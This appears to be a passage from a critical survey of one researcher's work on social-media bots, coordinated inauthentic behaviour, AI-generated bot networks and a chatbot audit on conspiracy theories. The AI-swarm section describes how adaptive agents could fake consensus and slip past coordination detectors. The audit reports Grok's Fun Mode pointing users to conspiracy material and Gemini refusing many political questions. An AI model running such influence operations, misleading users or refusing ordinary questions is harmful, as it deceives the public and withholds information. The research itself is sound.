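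*A Consideration of Coordinated Behaviour in the #AUKUS Conversation on X* (Graham, Linvill and colleagues, 2023) shows how the decision works in practice. The researchers, from QUT and Clemson University, examined 256,655 tweets from March 2023 about AUKUS, a security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. With a 60-second window and a minimum of two matches, the QUT method produced a network of 6,087 accounts. The Clemson team looked for other warning signs, such as unusual numbers of new accounts promoting the same hashtag.

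The researchers described seven coordinated groups and ranked them from most to least authentic, a ranking they called subjective. It ran from eight accounts associated with the Australian broadcaster 9News to hundreds of anonymous accounts that praised India and attacked Pakistan and China. The hardest to classify as authentic or inauthentic was a network of 204 accounts promoting the exiled Chinese businessman Miles Guo. The researchers believed that its members were real people who probably meant what they posted, but that some of them were running several accounts each.

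The best evidence of deception came from the order of posts. Ten of the pro-Indian accounts sent the same five messages in the same order, which suggests one operator or one program working through a list. Activists who share a slogan are much less likely to post in an identical sequence. Twitter later suspended all ten accounts.

### The Republican debate and Alexandria Digital

Graham and Katherine FitzGerald, a doctoral candidate at QUT, applied this kind of analysis to American politics in 2023. Republican presidential candidates held their first debate on 23 August. Donald Trump skipped it, and an interview he had recorded with Tucker Carlson went out at the same time on X, formerly Twitter. Graham and FitzGerald collected almost a million X posts and Reddit comments, using 11 hashtags and keywords to find the X posts. They analysed the data with Alexandria Digital, a patent-pending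 detection technology that Graham had developed.

By then, X had closed the free access that researchers had relied on. According to ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots* (2024), the QUT team paid the company $7,800 from a grant for a million tweets. At that price, repeated monitoring is expensive for a university.

The published summary of their report, *Bots, fake news and election conspiracies*, lists a coordinated network of more than 1,200 accounts promoting the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election. The network's content received over 3 million impressions. QUT's release calls these "views", but an impression means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for many. The summary also lists a bot network of 1,305 accounts, which included pro-Trump trolls, misleading news outlets and clickbait accounts. The researchers found no coordination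 on Reddit.

Some press accounts give the time window as 5 seconds and others as 60. The report's summary specifies neither a window nor a minimum number of matches. Sixty seconds is the toolkit's default and the setting in the AUKUS report, which FitzGerald and Graham co-wrote the following month, so it is the more likely figure for the main network. The difference matters especially during a live broadcast, when thousands of viewers react to the same remark at once and two strangers can easily repost the same clip within a minute. It would be much harder to explain by chance if they did so repeatedly within five seconds.

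Graham told ABC News that the study had found X's bot problem was worse than ever. Data from one evening cannot establish a trend without a comparable measurement from an earlier year. The finding that an active network was spreading a false claim does not depend on that comparison.

QUT reported a larger claim by Graham about the technology itself, that his methods detect malicious actors with greater sensitivity and accuracy than any current technology. The AUKUS report describes the combined QUT and Clemson approach in similar terms and mentions plans to bring it to market. Neither document gives an error rate. To support such a claim, the researchers would have to test Alexandria Digital and its competitors on accounts known to be real or fake, and publish how many fakes each one caught and how many real users it wrongly flagged.

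In the toolkit paper, submitted two months after QUT's release, Graham and colleagues write that no one has yet thoroughly compared the accuracy and reliability of methods for detecting coordination. No published evidence supports the claim that Alexandria Digital is the most accurate technology available, though it may do more than the open toolkit, and the AUKUS team's analysis of posting order is a real addition.

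### Caution over the Voice debate

In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to add an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, to the constitution. During the campaign, *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported on data from Graham showing that anonymous accounts, which often used hate speech, led the opposition to the Voice on Twitter. The data contained no evidence of bots, but some readers concluded that somebody must be paying for the accounts.

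Crikey asked Graham whether so many new accounts without real names proved manipulation. "It could be, it could not be," he replied, adding that he had seen the same patterns during the bushfires and the Victorian lockdowns. In 2020 he and his colleagues had taken similar signs as a reason to suspect sockpuppets. His later answer is the better reading of the evidence, because a divisive issue brings new people onto a platform, and people arguing about race or politics have ordinary reasons to hide their names, such as wanting to be abusive without consequences.

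## Work at the automated decision-making centre and views on AI-driven bots

Alongside his post at QUT, Graham is an associate investigator at ADM+S, which studies how automated systems make or shape decisions in areas such as news and media. Associate investigators at such centres contribute to particular projects, while chief investigators share responsibility for the research program and its grant. Graham's ADM+S profile does not include a joining date, but a project he co-led there had produced a publication by 2023.

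Graham and Jean Burgess, an associate director of ADM+S, were lead investigators of the centre's project *Platform governance of and by bots*, alongside three chief investigators. The project, now complete, studied how platforms and their communities control bots and how they use bots to manage people, for example by moderating comments automatically. One aim was to identify and promote bots that benefit a community, a possibility Graham and Ackland had raised in 2017.

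The only publication listed for the project is Carlon's *DadBot and What ‘He’ Reveals about Reddit’s Everyday Platform Culture*, which is about Reddit's "DadBots", programs best known for replying "Hi, I'm Dad" to other people's comments. Carlon treats them as a sign that communities can engage playfully with software that outsiders might call a nuisance. Carlon later studied Reddit bots that police other bots, and Bruns (2024) summarised a talk on the subject in *Understanding Reddit’s Bot Battles*. The popularity of a joke bot shows that people welcome some automation, but it helps little in deciding when a bot does more good than harm.

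### A mushroom invasion on Reddit

The project also planned a case study of a controversy about "bot-like" behaviour on Reddit, and Graham and Carlon later published one. In 2020 and 2021, accounts with names like "Anus_Fungi" spammed mushroom emojis across the site. In *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, Graham and Carlon (2026) argue that this apparent bot invasion was largely people imitating one another. They use "botting" for any repetitive posting, whether done by hand, with some automation or entirely by software.

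Graham and Carlon collected 9,728 comments containing a single mushroom emoji, posted between January 2020 and March 2023. They identified 155 "fungi" accounts using names, posting patterns, manual checks and the ban lists of two communities that hunt bots. They also closely read the 25 most upvoted posts in r/stopanusfungi, a subreddit that supposedly opposed the mushroom comments but received more of them than any other. Its members often upvoted these comments, and few cared whether the accounts were really bots.

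Of the 155 accounts, 83.2% posted ten or fewer mushroom comments, and only 8.4% posted more than 20. Low counts fit human imitators better than spam software, although a ban can also stop a bot after a few posts.

The same percentages leave most of the comments unexplained. Accounts with 20 or fewer mushroom comments could have written at most about 1,550 of the 9,728. The rest came from about 13 heavier posters or from people outside the 155. If a few of those 13 were automated, humans could have run most of the accounts in the invasion but written a much smaller share of the comments.

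### The panic about bots

*Bots and Moral Panic* takes its main case from Terry Hughes, a coral scientist at James Cook University. In January 2024, he noticed that hundreds of accounts that otherwise promoted cryptocurrencies were tweeting about the damage agricultural runoff does to the Great Barrier Reef. They all said much the same thing in slightly different words. A month later, bots were tweeting about marine debris. Some people suspected a plot to distract from climate change.

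Graham ran the tweets through bot and AI detectors and told ABC that AI had generated all of the text. Detectors make mistakes on texts as short as a tweet, but the repeated formula supports his conclusion. He suspected that the network was recruiting followers and ageing its accounts so that someone could sell or repurpose them. It probably was not trying to sway opinion about the reef. Many of the bots replied to other bots.

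In the chapter, Graham accepts that large language models, AI systems that can write fluent prose, have made convincing bots much cheaper, but he objects to the moral panic about them. A moral panic is public alarm that casts a group as a threat to society, usually out of proportion to the harm it does. Graham argues that treating bots as outsiders who are destroying democracy hides the ordinary work many of them do and makes it seem natural that platforms profit from attention. In his view, it also encourages people to condemn bots without explaining which values they are applying.

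Every reef bot that Hughes found had a verification badge, which X sold for $8 a month, so the company was earning money from accounts that its owner had promised to remove.

Graham makes three proposals. He wants education that calms the panic and stresses collective as well as individual responsibility. He wants regulators to coordinate across platforms to make low-quality automation less profitable. He also wants people to judge bots in context, weighing the risk to knowledge against the social benefit, instead of sorting them into good and bad. The second proposal would do the most to address the reef bots, because people would have little reason to age fake accounts they couldn't resell.

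Some of his comments to journalists have been less reassuring. He told ABC that platforms were like a farm whose owner had never heard of wolves, and that "the gates are open". In June 2025 he described "bot babble" to RMIT, meaning AI-generated chatter that floods social media and creates the impression of a groundswell of support. This is a stronger claim than his earlier view of the reef bots, but the two are compatible because chatter can mislead people unintentionally, though only if it reaches them.

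### Warnings about AI swarms

Other researchers think the alarm is justified because the next generation of bots will be different in kind. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe "swarms" of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with little supervision. These agents have persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses in real time, and can work across platforms. *Science* published the paper, by 22 authors, in January 2026.

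Their central concern is false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members think independently. One operator running thousands of apparently unrelated personas could exploit that habit and undermine that independence. Operators of older botnets tried to do this by repeating messages, which made the bots easy to spot.

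Varied wording and irregular timing would also weaken methods like Graham's Coordination Network Toolkit, which searches for accounts doing the same thing at nearly the same time. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend monitoring for unusual coordination to make manipulation harder, though they expect attackers to adapt.

They describe the harms as conditional and point out that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute that partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. This is plausible, but making posts cheaper to produce does not automatically increase the number of people who see them.

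*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from large volumes of AI-generated political content. Its definition requires agents to adapt to feedback and pursue an influence objective together, so the reef bots do not appear to qualify. According to RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), at least one cybersecurity firm argues that swarms already exist.

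The two sides disagree more about how dangerous bots are than about remedies. Schroeder and colleagues also want to reduce the profits from manipulation, and they warn that false accusations of being a bot can discredit real people. Graham's chapter is persuasive about the commercial bots he examined, but it gives little reason to think that a well-run political swarm would be equally harmless, and regulators who waited for proof of harm might discover it late.

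### Who is behind the bots?

In 2024 Graham said that a foreign state was probably behind bots posting in favour of the Australian senator Linda Reynolds and the mining billionaire Gina Rinehart. State involvement is hard to establish, as evidence from similar networks that year shows.

In the closest comparable case, on 3 August 2024, at least 437 bots claimed to have attended a rally by the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre in the small Ontario town of Kirkland Lake. Each message was slightly different, which suggested that a language model had written them. Many people blamed the Conservatives, and others suspected a foreign power. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *August 3 bot activity on X related to rally in Kirkland Lake* (2024) reports no evidence that either was responsible. The bots posted about all sorts of recent news, and only incidentally about Canada.

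Very few Canadians saw the original posts, but several million heard about the incident through the argument and media coverage that followed. This is a good example of the kind of panic Graham describes, but it is also a problem for his account of bot babble, because the bots created no groundswell of support for Poilievre.

Other evidence makes foreign involvement more plausible. CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024) identified at least 5,000 fake X accounts that an AI system almost certainly controlled. The accounts mostly engaged with American politics but also amplified divisive issues in Australia. The security company found strong links to China, including the likely use of a Chinese-language model. It also thought one person with high-end consumer hardware might have built the system.

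Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, studied a later network whose AI-assisted accounts posed as people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines. They judged that it very likely originated in China. Neither finding concerns the Reynolds and Rinehart bots specifically, and a network that originates in a country does not necessarily work for that country's government.

Graham's claim is therefore possible but unproven. Praise for an Australian politician could come from a state, a paid marketing service or a program that picks subjects from the news. His explanation of the reef bots allowed for this sort of commercial activity and would have been a better starting point here too. To show state involvement, investigators would need evidence such as payments, account registrations or the operators' identities, much of which only the platform or a government can obtain.

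### How much of the internet is bots?

In March 2026 Graham told LiSTNR that almost everything people interact with online is "some kind of bot". He conservatively estimated that 10 to 15% of accounts are bots, and said the "dead internet theory", the idea that bots have largely replaced people online, may be overstated. These remarks sound contradictory, partly because counts of traffic, posts and accounts measure different things.

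RMIT cites estimates that bots generate more than half of web traffic, meaning requests to websites, but those bots include programs such as search-engine crawlers, which never post anything. It puts bots' share of online chatter about global events at 20%. Their share of accounts can be lower still, because one bot can post far more than a person. If 90 people on a site each post once a day and ten bots each post 20 times, bots make up 10% of the accounts but write 69% of the posts.

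Fake accounts are a separate category and need not be bots. Meta estimates that about 4% of its more than three billion monthly users are fake, according to Fowler (2026), in *You’ve Been Arguing With an Internet Bot*. That figure covers Facebook and Instagram, whereas Graham did not specify a platform for his estimate.

ABC supported Graham's statement that X's bot problem was worse than ever with research by the cybersecurity firm CHEQ, which had classed three-quarters of the traffic from X to its clients' websites as fake, compared with under 3% each for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The research covered three days of clicks and did not show how many of X's accounts were bots or whether the number had grown, so citing it can make the claim look better supported than it is.

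Graham's figure of 10 to 15% is a reasonable guess, though LiSTNR doesn't report how he reached it. None of these counts supports the claim of "almost everything". That claim would be more accurate if "bot" included the software that ranks search results and fills social media feeds, but few listeners would understand the word that way.

### Musk's posts on X

In the same interview, Graham described platforms as "little empires that operate according to their own rules". In 2024, he and Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar at Monash University, had tried to measure Elon Musk's influence on X, which Musk owns, by examining whether the platform had begun to favour his posts and those of Republicans. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July that year, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally.

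Andrejevic and Graham had some reason for suspicion, because Musk had reportedly put about 80 engineers to work boosting his posts in 2023, after President Joe Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl outperformed his. *Tech billionaire Elon Musk’s social media posts have had a ‘sudden boost’* (Andrejevic and Graham, 2024) compared Musk's account with prominent political ones from 1 January to 25 October 2024. These included Tucker Carlson, Jack Posobiec and Donald Trump Jr. on the right, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris on the left.

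They looked for the date of any change with CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total of how far each observation falls above or below the average. In normal times the differences roughly cancel out, but after a lasting change the total moves steadily in one direction. The break came on 13 July. They then compared the change in Musk's engagement with the change in everyone else's:

| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for the other accounts | Musk's extra growth relative to theirs |
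|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The last column divides Musk's growth by that of the others. If views had started at 100 for both, they would have reached 238 for Musk, 52% more than the 157 for the others. His advantage was greatest in views, the measure that a change to the feed would affect most directly.

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports the result in absolute terms, as a boost of about 6.4 million views beyond the rise for other accounts. That number overstates the difference in treatment because Musk's posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than the others' posts. The same 57% rise for everyone would have increased his lead by about 2.5 million, and subtracting this leaves a boost of roughly 3.9 million.

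The evidence for a Republican advantage was weaker. The second part of the study covered 56,184 posts from five accounts on each side and placed the break on 14 July. Republican accounts already had more views before that date, and afterwards they gained an additional 952,300. Retweets and the other measures did not differ significantly between the parties.

A method that finds the date of a change cannot identify its cause. The shooting was among the biggest news stories of the year, and Musk had just involved himself in it. *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a critical post on the blog Pixel Envy, points out that the working paper never mentions the shooting, although Andrejevic and Graham open their article for general readers with it. It also objects that the Democratic accounts all belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators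 and Trump's son. A surge in news could easily affect those groups differently.

In a passage of the working paper quoted by Gizmodo, Graham and Andrejevic conclude cautiously that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift" in Musk's favour. In their article, they acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to the company, but add that "it would be surprising if he were not tilting the platform" towards Trump. That judgement rests more on Musk's past conduct than on the new data. The study gives good evidence that his posts gained more attention than those of the comparison accounts, but much weaker evidence that X changed its algorithm to make this happen. Records of how often the feed showed his posts to people who did not follow him would help to show whether the algorithm was responsible.

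### Chatbots and conspiracy theories

Researchers can test a chatbot from outside more easily than a social media feed because they can put the same question to each system. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test chatbots on nine conspiracy theories. Katherine FitzGerald led the study, and Graham was one of its six authors. *Media and Communication* published it in 2026 (Bruns, *AI and Conspiracy Theories*, 2026).

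Five of the theories were old: chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks as an inside job, Barack Obama's supposed birth in Kenya, and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. Four were new when the team collected its data in November 2024, including the claims that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton and that Trump had staged the July shooting. The researchers wrote questions for a "casually curious" user who might have heard a rumour and wanted to know more. Some questions were neutral and others were leading, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

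They coded each answer for ten features, including whether it countered the theory with facts, cited reliable sources or presented both sides as equally credible. They counted Grok's playful "Fun Mode" as a separate system, making seven in all:

| System | Main pattern in its answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Most consistent in countering with facts and citing reliable sources |
| Microsoft Copilot | Often countered with facts but did not direct users to reliable sources |
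| ChatGPT 3.5 | Often directed users to reliable sources but countered with facts less |
| ChatGPT 4 Mini | Generally countered the theories, but suggested that "more truths" about Kennedy's death might emerge |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gave stock refusals to 36 questions, especially on politics |
| Grok-2 Mini | Often countered with facts but also gave both sides |
| Grok-2 Mini "Fun Mode" | Joked, avoided taking a position and pointed users to conspiracy material |

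Leading questions made little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. The subject mattered more: racist theories drew the most explicit disapproval, although the two coders agreed less about disapproval than about any other feature, and questions about Kennedy brought the most non-committal answers.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies design safeguards selectively, with particular attention to racism and to national traumas such as 9/11. Their results fit this explanation, but the researchers could not see the chatbots' instructions or training data. A chatbot may also answer questions about 9/11 well because it was trained on many articles debunking conspiracy theories about the attacks.

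Kennedy's assassination is a doubtful test of safeguards. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that he was probably killed as a result of a conspiracy, so an answer that mentions the possibility is not necessarily a failure. FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that open questions remain. Sending users to websites that promote 9/11 conspiracy theories, as Grok did, is a clearer fault.

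The makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have since replaced all the versions tested, and X removed the button for Fun Mode in December 2024. Copilot and Perplexity have kept their names but now run on different models. The rankings are therefore out of date. The researchers also asked each question on its own, without follow-ups, so the audit does not show how the systems would have responded in 2024 to a user who kept pressing for a different answer.
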